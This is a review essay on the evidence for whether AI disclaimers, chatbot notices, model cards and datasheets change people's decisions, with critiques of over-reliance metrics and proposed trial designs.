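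Asking people how much a warning influenced them is even less useful. Todkar had 52 people rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI, giving 378 responses. The paragraphs came with a disclaimer in small type, a bold one, a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The bold disclaimer scored highest, at 3.40, but the differences between placements were not significant. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average, so the question measures very little.

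Todkar's subtitle says that disclaimers "create overconfidence." The evidence is written comments, such as one from a participant who found the AI more credible because it seemed aware of its limits. Some users may well react this way, but the paper doesn't report whether people trusted paragraphs with a disclaimer more than those without one, and it has no measure of accuracy to compare with their confidence.

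### Disclaimers and accepted answers

Some trials have recorded what people do with an AI's answer after a warning. Bo and colleagues had participants answer two difficult logic questions from the U.S. law school admission test, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. The advice was right about half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted in red, and a third got an argument that only implied the answer.

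The table covers cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. The last row estimates discernment (d′) from the group averages.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Discernment, d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

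With the disclaimer, people accepted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. It was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two (p = .04). It also improved calibration in one respect. People who followed the AI's advice became more confident in their answer, but with the disclaimer this increase was smaller when the advice was wrong.

Participants who saw the disclaimer found ChatGPT's advice less helpful than the control group did, but not significantly less accurate. An evaluator who asked only whether the advice seemed accurate would have missed the improvement in how people used it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the reverse pattern.

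The improvement may not hold up, though. The disclaimer was the same under every answer, so it couldn't help anyone tell which answers were wrong. It could help only by making people think harder, but they spent little more time on the advice than the control group did. They also couldn't follow the disclaimer's recommendation, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Bo and colleagues also made many comparisons, so one p-value of .04 may be due to chance.

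The same disclaimer had no such benefit in a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The disclaimer made people move less toward the AI's estimate on average but did not make them significantly better at choosing when to follow it, as one would expect from a warning that never varies.

A warning carries more information if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer has a warning, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the warning appears on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance that an answer with a warning is wrong rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The phishing warnings that appeared only on fake emails were an extreme case.

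Highlighting uncertain words was an attempt at such a selective warning, but people who saw the highlights rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. A language model's uncertainty about a word isn't the same as uncertainty about whether its answer is true, and Bo and colleagues suspect that the highlight colors confused people. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail. In one study they reviewed, such descriptions improved both error detection and reliance in three kinds of tasks. This fits the earlier finding that telling people about an AI's weakness on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance.

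*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard notice. In the trial, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three invented patients, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

The warning clearly didn't have a dramatic effect, but the paper's title overstates the result. Without a warning, the rate of changing a diagnosis was 15.3%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the rate with a warning could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. Students ignored ChatGPT most of the time even without a warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The trial also couldn't measure over-reliance, because the researchers had written every case to fit both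 diagnoses, which meant that switching between them wasn't a mistake.

Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it (p = .059). The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the warning led some students to explain their disagreement without changing their diagnosis, and counting changed answers would not detect that effect.

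### Do people check after a warning?

Most warnings tell people to check AI output, so whether they check is the most obvious thing to measure. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked it at least sometimes, as did most of the 1,000 American AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey.

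Records of what users do look less reassuring. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and logged how they used the references. Students used ChatGPT's references most, but even for those the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above four out of five. The rates are rough because the sample was so small, but one might expect these students to check references more than usual because they had been asked to evaluate the answers.

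The surveys and the logs are consistent with each other. A person who checks one answer in twenty can honestly say that she checks sometimes, and she may use a search engine instead of the chatbot's links. The surveys therefore can't show how often people check, or whether they check the answers that need it.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured checking more fully with a browser extension that recorded which websites people visited. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some participants always checked and others never did. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, explained this better than the answers did. If checking is mostly a habit, a warning has to change the habit of people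 who never check, and it may not help those who always do.

The extension also showed that opening a source doesn't guarantee a successful check. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. This is only a correlation, and participants earned ten pence per question whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to search carefully.

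Yazan and colleagues varied how warm the chatbot sounded, but they didn't test a warning. None of the warning experiments described above recorded whether people opened a source. Nearly all of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or checking. Researchers could fill this gap by showing a warning to a random half of participants and logging the sites that everyone visits. They would also need to include correct chatbot answers, since a warning that made people check everything would take up their time and might not help them find more errors.

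Without such trials, designers may choose warnings by how much people like them. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight the helpful and unhelpful parts of possible notices. Respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check results and give feedback. The preferred wording may work better because it tells people what to do. But a warning people dislike might be more effective, and the highlighting exercise can't show which works better.

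### Notices that the law requires

Lawmakers have started to require notices on chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which people use for social contact. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must state clearly that it is artificial. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, during long conversations, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break.

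The basic label in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment closely resembles the first of these notices, and it had no detectable effect on any rating. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. The plain label Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested was based on the same idea and did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

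The experiments suggest that lawmakers shouldn't count on a notice that a chatbot is an AI to protect people who already know that. These rules could still be useful. The first California notice is meant for situations in which people might mistake the chatbot for a human, but almost everybody in the British experiment knew they were talking to an AI. People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their behavior.

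Both experiments tested adults in a single short conversation and collected their ratings afterwards. Neither tested minors, people who have talked to the same companion for months, or the reminder to take a break. The reminder's effect on behavior would be unusually easy to test, because operators already record when conversations end. They could randomize its timing or wording and see whether young users stop, and whether they come back ten minutes later.

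The law doesn't require operators to provide this evidence. It requires them to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many such referrals they have issued. Those figures won't show how many users contacted the service.

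## Is there evidence that model cards change anyone's decisions?

A chatbot notice reaches people who already have an answer in front of them. A model card addresses someone at an earlier stage, who is deciding which AI model to build into a product or whether to use one at all. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2018. According to Google's *Model Cards*, they wanted to help a model's end users judge how and when to use it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, list the nine sections of the original proposal:

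- basic details, such as the version and who made it
- intended uses, and uses for which the model is unsuitable
- factors that affect performance, such as lighting or the group a person belongs to
- the metrics used to measure performance
- the data used to test the model
- the data used to train it
- test results broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

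*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, called a datasheet, so that developers can pick a dataset that suits their task.

Bhat and colleagues give an example of a good card, for an Nvidia model that finds people, bags and faces in photos. The card warns that the model may fail when the target is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when something hides more than a fifth of it, or when the picture is dark. A company that runs an unlit parking lot might therefore choose another model. This can happen only if the developer writes the limit down and someone at the company finds, reads, understands and acts on the card. Most research has been about what developers write.

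The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their frontier models are longer and broader than model cards. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprints of Trust* that a system card covers the whole product, including the filters, interface and monitoring around the model. OpenAI's system cards also report safety tests and evaluations by outside organizations such as METR. Companies use the names inconsistently. Google calls its Gemini documents model cards, and Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

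Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue that a company that knows an AI system's weaknesses can add safeguards, such as having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. Researchers could test this by seeing whether companies add such checks after reading a system card. None of the experiments with readers described below used a system card.

State laws also focus on publication. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. A framework can help hold a developer to its own rules even if no customer reads it, but publishing it doesn't show that anyone uses AI differently.

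### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards contained each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
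| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about one card in six had a section on the model's limits. Liang and colleagues found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed limits that developers mentioned elsewhere. Having a section also doesn't guarantee useful content, since only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed improper uses.

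These figures are four years old, and Hugging Face has grown a lot since. Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025 and reported that over half of the repositories had incomplete documentation.

Other reviews found similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that developers covered ethical considerations least often. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents, including 30 that were not presented as following the model card format, and found that only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model. Some information was too vague to help anyone choose a model. For example, one card described a language model as Dutch but didn't indicate whether it suited news, social media or other text.

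Developers may leave a model's limitations out of its card partly because limitations are hard to describe. Hugging Face ran a user study to find out which sections matter to different readers. According to Liang and colleagues, the study identified the sections on uses and limitations as the hardest to write.

### Helping people write better cards

Bhat and colleagues tested whether software could help. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to the program where data scientists write code. The panel shows the sections of a model card with explanations and examples, and warns writers about empty sections. The researchers told 16 data scientists about the model card format and randomly gave half the tool. Everyone then had to improve and update a flawed card.

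Three of the eight people with the tool added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, compared with none of the eight people without the tool. In a study this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The tool also displayed an ethics heading, so people may have written something mainly to fill the space.

The tool didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code. People with the tool fixed nine of a possible 24, and people without it fixed ten. The paper's abstract mentions a benefit for "long-term documentation quality and accountability". But the sessions lasted about an hour, and the authors acknowledge that they couldn't observe long-term effects.

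Even a clear improvement in model cards would show only that people wrote them better. To learn whether better cards make AI use safer, researchers would have to give readers the better and worse cards and compare what the readers do.

### Why more downloads aren't safer use

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how often a model is downloaded, and their study is the main evidence on what people do outside a laboratory. In November 2022, a member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models without new cards.

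Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across the 42 models that received new cards, but nearly all of the increase came from the second of two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in that batch rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch, which had received their cards a week earlier, rose by only 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for models without new cards.

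Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. Chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well.

The researchers drew both sets of models from the same pool, but they don't describe assigning the new cards at random. If the models given new cards were already becoming more popular, their downloads would have risen anyway. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomized studies. For now, their results suggest that a detailed card may attract users to some models.

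Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people chose a model. One language model on Hugging Face had more than 22 million downloads a month in 2022, according to Bhat and colleagues. A program that downloads a model each time it starts can add to a download count without anyone looking at the card.

Even if every download were a person's choice, more downloads could mean more misuse. Suppose 100 people consider a model that suits the tasks of only 70 of them. One possible card makes the model sound attractive, and another clearly states its main limit.

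| | No card | Attractive card | Card with a clear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads for suitable tasks (of 70) | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| Downloads for unsuitable tasks (of 30) | 20 | 27 | 3 |
| All downloads | 70 | 90 | 63 |
| Change in downloads | – | +29% | −10% |

In this invented example, the attractive card raises downloads by 29% but leads seven more people to use the model for something it can't do well. The card that clearly states a limit prevents 17 of the 20 unsuitable downloads, but an evaluator who counted only downloads would call it a failure.

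### What readers understand

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). The analysts used AI models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They looked at the model card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in a more general way, and one mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly weren't sure they were right.

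The analysts then tried an interactive card for the same model. It had a plainer summary and warnings about results from small samples, and it let them test the model on their own sentences. Eighteen found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

These are favorable reactions and stated intentions. Participants all saw the ordinary card first and then a demonstration of the interactive one, so the interactive one may have seemed clearer partly because they already knew something about the model. The study also didn't score whether they could judge if the model suited a particular task.

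Some of the analysts' comments suggest why even a readable card might not change people's choices. One analyst asked how anyone would know which uses were "unintended". Two worried that more detailed guidance on ethics and safety could give readers a false sense of security.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact Assessment Card* that Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts shorter and longer model cards. People found the longer cards harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. The two ratings may therefore favor different lengths, and neither shows which card would help someone notice that the AI is wrong for the job.

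### Noticing a problem in the data

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps people notice problems. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system that a chain of jewelry stores wanted to use against repeat thieves. The engineers had to consider whether and how to use 171 photos, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. A system trained on such photos may make more mistakes about women and people who aren't white.

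Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the 23 engineers, chosen at random. It acknowledged that the photos came mostly from white men. All the engineers thought aloud while they worked for about 25 minutes, and Boyd then interviewed them.

Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet, but Boyd had handed it to them for an observed task. Engineers at work might have to look for a datasheet first, and nobody would be watching whether they read it.

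Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem, which suggests that the datasheet prompted them. However, if datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 22% of the time.

The difference was smaller for the problem that the datasheet explicitly described. According to one of Boyd's tables, five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet brought up bias in the photos while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. (The table's entries for this problem add up to 17 engineers, while the text reports 15, so these counts may be slightly off.)

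Boyd asked the engineers directly about ethical or legal issues during the interview, and by the end all 12 without a datasheet had named at least one problem. They seem to have known about such problems but not thought of them during the task. A datasheet may work partly as a reminder, as phishing lessons seem to. If so, a short question at the right moment might work as well.

Counting readers would not show how two engineers reacted to the datasheet. One read all of it but jokingly dismissed much of the content as irrelevant to the task. The other was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, since someone might already have discussed the concerns, but still read it critically.

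A datasheet should also lead engineers to act on the problems they notice. An engineer can remark that the photos show mostly white men and still use them. A stricter test would count how many engineers reject the photos or insist on collecting better ones.

### Better arguments, but no right answer

Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that summarizes an AI system's risks, benefits, data and safeguards, and compared it with a full report on the same topics. Each of the 235 participants read the card for one supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read license plates in the parking lot. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system.

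| | Email quality (1–5), report → card | Average time, report → card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| General public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 70% |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, and most preferred it, so the card did better on both measured performance and self-reports. The two measures didn't fully match, since members of the public liked the card most but improved least.

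Two of the paper's authors graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. To get the top score, an email needed a clear recommendation and varied arguments on topics such as risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The card has sections on all of these topics, so a person could score well by working through its headings.

The grades also don't measure whether people made good decisions. Participants could support or oppose either system without being marked wrong, so a well-argued email in favor of a dangerous system could have earned full marks. Because everyone had either the card or the report, the experiment can't show whether reading either one changed people's minds.

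### A test with a right answer

Researchers could test whether a model card changes decisions by having people choose between two models when a limitation listed on one card determines the right choice. For example, participants might need a model that detects people in security-camera footage. Model A is more accurate in daylight but misses many people in the dark, while Model B is slightly less accurate in daylight but works well at night. The researchers would confirm these differences on real images beforehand.

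Half of the participants, chosen at random, would pick a model for a store that is open only during the day, and the other half would pick one for an unlit parking lot at night. In each group, a random half would get a card for Model A that includes its weakness in the dark, and the rest would get the same card without that information. Model B's card would be the same for everyone and wouldn't mention darkness.

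The daytime task is needed because a warning might simply put people off Model A. The table shows invented results for a card that helps people choose and for one that only makes them wary.

| Share who choose Model B | Limit omitted | Limit stated, readers apply it | Limit stated, readers only become wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot at night (B is right) | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Store by day (A is right) | 10% | 10% | 30% |

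The two cards do equally well for the parking lot, and only the results for the store tell them apart.

The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the middle column with about 500 people, 125 in each of the four groups. That is roughly twice as many as Bogucka and colleagues recruited, and participants could do the task online in a few minutes.

Participants should have to click a link to open each card, as they might at work. The researchers could then record who opened Model A's card and how long they spent reading about the model's limits. After participants chose a model, the researchers could ask what they remembered from the card about darkness. If few people opened the card, clearer text wouldn't help much. If most people remembered the limit but still chose Model A for the parking lot, the card would need to explain what the limit means for a particular task.

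The researchers could also ask people how well they understood the card and how sure they were of their choice, and check whether these ratings rise when the choices improve.

The trial could give another group a vague disclaimer, such as a statement that Model A may not work well in all conditions. In Liang and colleagues' study, about 89% of the limitations sections on cards for the 100 most downloaded models included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. A vague disclaimer is the same for both tasks, so it probably wouldn't help readers choose.

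## Which measures do studies of people and AI choose, and why?

The proposed trial of model cards measures behavior. Researchers know which model is right for a task and record which one people choose. Experiments in which an AI gives advice can work the same way, and Raees and Papangelis reviewed the ones that do. They searched two databases for research published since 2018 and kept 22 studies from 729 results.

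| Measure | Studies that used it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (explained below) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (explained below) | 9 |
| Self-reported trust | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agreed with the AI | 8 |
| Self-reported confidence | 8 |

Twenty of the 22 studies collected self-reports of some kind, but always alongside behavior, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of whether people relied on the AI at the right times. They excluded studies that measured only trust, and even studies that only counted how often people agreed with the AI. Their review therefore can't show how often studies use self-reports alone.

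Even among the 13 studies that reported over-reliance, four had no separate measure of how often people rejected right advice, according to the review's table. In those four, it is hard to tell whether people got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just trusted all advice less.

Twenty studies used lay participants, mostly crowd workers recruited and paid online. Seven simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide exactly when it is wrong. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer about a stranger's loan application loses very little, so experiments with crowd workers may not show how a loan officer would behave.

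### How common is self-report alone?

An older review, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives a better idea of which measures studies choose, because it didn't require studies to include a behavioral measure. It surveyed more than 100 papers and listed the measures in each. In its table, 48 papers measured trust in the AI or reliance on it. Of these, 20 used only self-reports, 24 used only behavior, and four used both. A few of the 20 also checked whether people's decisions were accurate. Only four papers measured over-reliance, while 15 measured how often people accepted the AI's suggestions. So researchers who recorded behavior often didn't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice.

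That review predates ChatGPT. Seaborn (2025), in *ChatGPT and U(X)*, examined 64 studies of people using ChatGPT and found that 131 of their 143 outcome measures (92%) were self-reports. But Seaborn searched for terms such as "user experience" and "user perception", which are more likely to find studies of how people feel, and 19 of the 64 studies were surveys. So the share of self-reports is probably lower in research on whether people use chatbots safely.

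Reviews of neighboring fields also found many studies that relied on self-report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) covers research on whether robots and virtual characters lose people's trust when they look almost human. It found 24 studies that measured trust directly, mostly with surveys, and seven that inferred it from behavior. In five of those seven, people responded to pictures or imaginary scenarios and never interacted with a robot or character. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on robots, 23.5% of papers combined several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and behavior. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that papers about AI used self-reports disproportionately more than the review's main group of papers did, possibly because research on AI is younger.

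None of these reviews specifically covers trainings, warnings or model cards. Their counts also depend on what researchers call behavior. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) measured sharing, which it treats as a "proactive behavior", by how strongly people agreed that they would share an answer with a friend. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) treats people's intention to use an adviser again as a "behavioral proxy". Both measures are stated intentions, which often change more than actual behavior does.

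### Reliance relative to a first answer

The basic over-reliance rate can blame the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway. If Dana believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a chatbot agrees, she accepts a wrong answer, but the chatbot hasn't misled her. To separate such cases, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this procedure in 2023:

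relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose Dana answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way.

| Dana's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
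| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 33 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Most measures make Dana's use of the AI look like a success. Suppose she rates her trust in it at six out of seven, her accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, and her final answers agree with the AI's 96% of the time. She switched to the AI's answer in 33 of the 35 cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right, so her relative AI reliance is 94%. But her relative self-reliance is only 20%, because she kept just two of the ten right answers that the AI disagreed with. The AI alone would also have scored 85%, so Dana's judgment didn't improve on its accuracy.

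If a course taught her to keep seven of those ten answers, her accuracy would rise to 90% and her agreement with the AI would fall to 91%. An evaluator who treated agreement as a sign of success would think the course was slightly harmful.

Studies can also report very different over-reliance rates for the same behavior because they calculate the rate differently. Dana accepted 13 of the AI's 15 wrong answers, so her over-reliance rate is 87% by the basic formula. Another formula, in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, divides the number of right answers a person gave up by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. By that formula, her rate is 8 ÷ 45, or 18%.

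The two relative measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when the AI explained its advice with examples than when it pointed to features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than without them. The examples seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

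A combined score can hide whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

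A drawback of relative measures is that asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) mentions an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. People usually don't write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, so the two-step procedure may make them look more careful than they are in ordinary life.

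Another problem is that few answers count toward relative self-reliance. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged ten emails or ten photos of birds, and the AI was wrong about two of them. If participants had answered before seeing the advice, each would have had at most two chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice, so a person's score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers could still compare large groups this way, but they would learn little about any one person.

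### When people prefer the less useful AI

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether easier measures lead to the same conclusions as realistic ones. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, each with an explanation from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was correct on 75% of the meals. For half of the photos, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

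In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the task researchers care about. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendations and explanations and made the decisions themselves.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
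| Real task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer would have chosen the similar meals based on the proxy task, but the ingredients based on ratings from the real task. Yet people in the real task caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference either, because with the AI right three-quarters of the time, the figures in the table work out to about 74% for the similar meals and 73% for the ingredients.

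Bogani and colleagues' results for phishing emails show the same pattern. People who saw only the AI's verdict classified 81% of the emails correctly, and people who also saw the features behind the verdict classified 83% correctly, which was not a significant difference. On the emails the AI got wrong, however, the first group classified 55% correctly and the second group 68%.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably not a fluke, though it concerns only one kind of task with low stakes. Ratings were misleading about which kind of explanation was better, but not about whether explanations helped. People trusted the AI more when it gave any explanation than when it gave none, and they also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%).

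Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do so during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. Thinking aloud may have had the same effect on the engineers in Boyd's study of datasheets.

### How far trust and reliance come apart

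Organizations that build or evaluate AI have also combined self-reports with other measures. METR compared developers' impressions of how much time AI saved them with the times they had recorded. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research had 2,400 people in six countries talk to a chatbot that was more humanlike for some participants than for others. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot and decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it in a game with real incentives.

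On average, the two measures agreed. The most humanlike version did not significantly raise self-reported trust, and people entrusted it with almost the same number of points as the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in the game. But people engaged more with the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations. (Engagement is the number of messages in the paper's text, but their length in its figure.) An evaluator who took long conversations as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that people trusted the most humanlike version more.

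The results for single countries are less clear. Self-reported trust rose among Brazilians and fell among Japanese participants who saw one of the humanlike versions, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention no matching changes in the game. But with about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also made 108 comparisons between versions within countries, and about five of those would be significant by chance. The study therefore provides little evidence that what people say about trust differs from how they act on it. The game also didn't measure reliance, because entrusting points to a chatbot is different from accepting its answers.

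For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. The students distrusted AI but used it a lot because it was available at 2 a.m. and didn't judge them. If this is common, a course that lowers trust in AI may not reduce how much students use it, since trust isn't why they use it.

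The study suggests this explanation, but eight interviews can't establish how often it applies. Pal and colleagues also had no logs of how often the students used AI, only what they said about it. Frequent use is different from over-reliance. One student said she knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it in private. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, distrusts it and checks its answers may be using it as a safety course would recommend.

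Other evidence suggests that trust and reliance are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior, far more than self-rated AI literacy accounted for in tests of knowledge. But that behavior included following both right and wrong advice, so ratings of trust and reliance may help predict how often people follow an AI without showing whether they follow it when they should.

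People's trust in an AI can also change when its accuracy doesn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review the output of systems whose true accuracy stayed constant. People who reviewed objects detected in images thought the system became less accurate over time, while those who reviewed the topics of texts thought it became more accurate. An evaluator who asked about accuracy before and after a month of use could therefore record a change that neither the course being evaluated nor the AI had caused.

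### What behavioral measures cost

Studies of self-reported confidence are cheap partly because they can use few participants. The table shows how many people a trial needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises by half a standard deviation | 64 |
| Share of people who make an error falls from 10% to 8% | about 3,200 |
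| Share of people who make an error falls from 50% to 40% | about 390 |

Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $5 each for a ten-minute task. At that rate, participants would cost $640 for the first trial and $32,000 for the second. Researchers who measure errors also have to design a task, find or plant wrong answers, and confirm which answers are right, whereas a question about confidence takes a few seconds at the end of a course.

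The comparison between the first two rows is not entirely fair to behavioral measures, because half a standard deviation is a large change and a fall from 10% to 8% is a small one, even though it prevents a fifth of the errors. The third row also shows errors falling by a fifth, but that trial can be much smaller because errors are more common. This is one reason to test people on items that many of them get wrong. But a course may help more, or less, with those items than with the ones people usually meet.

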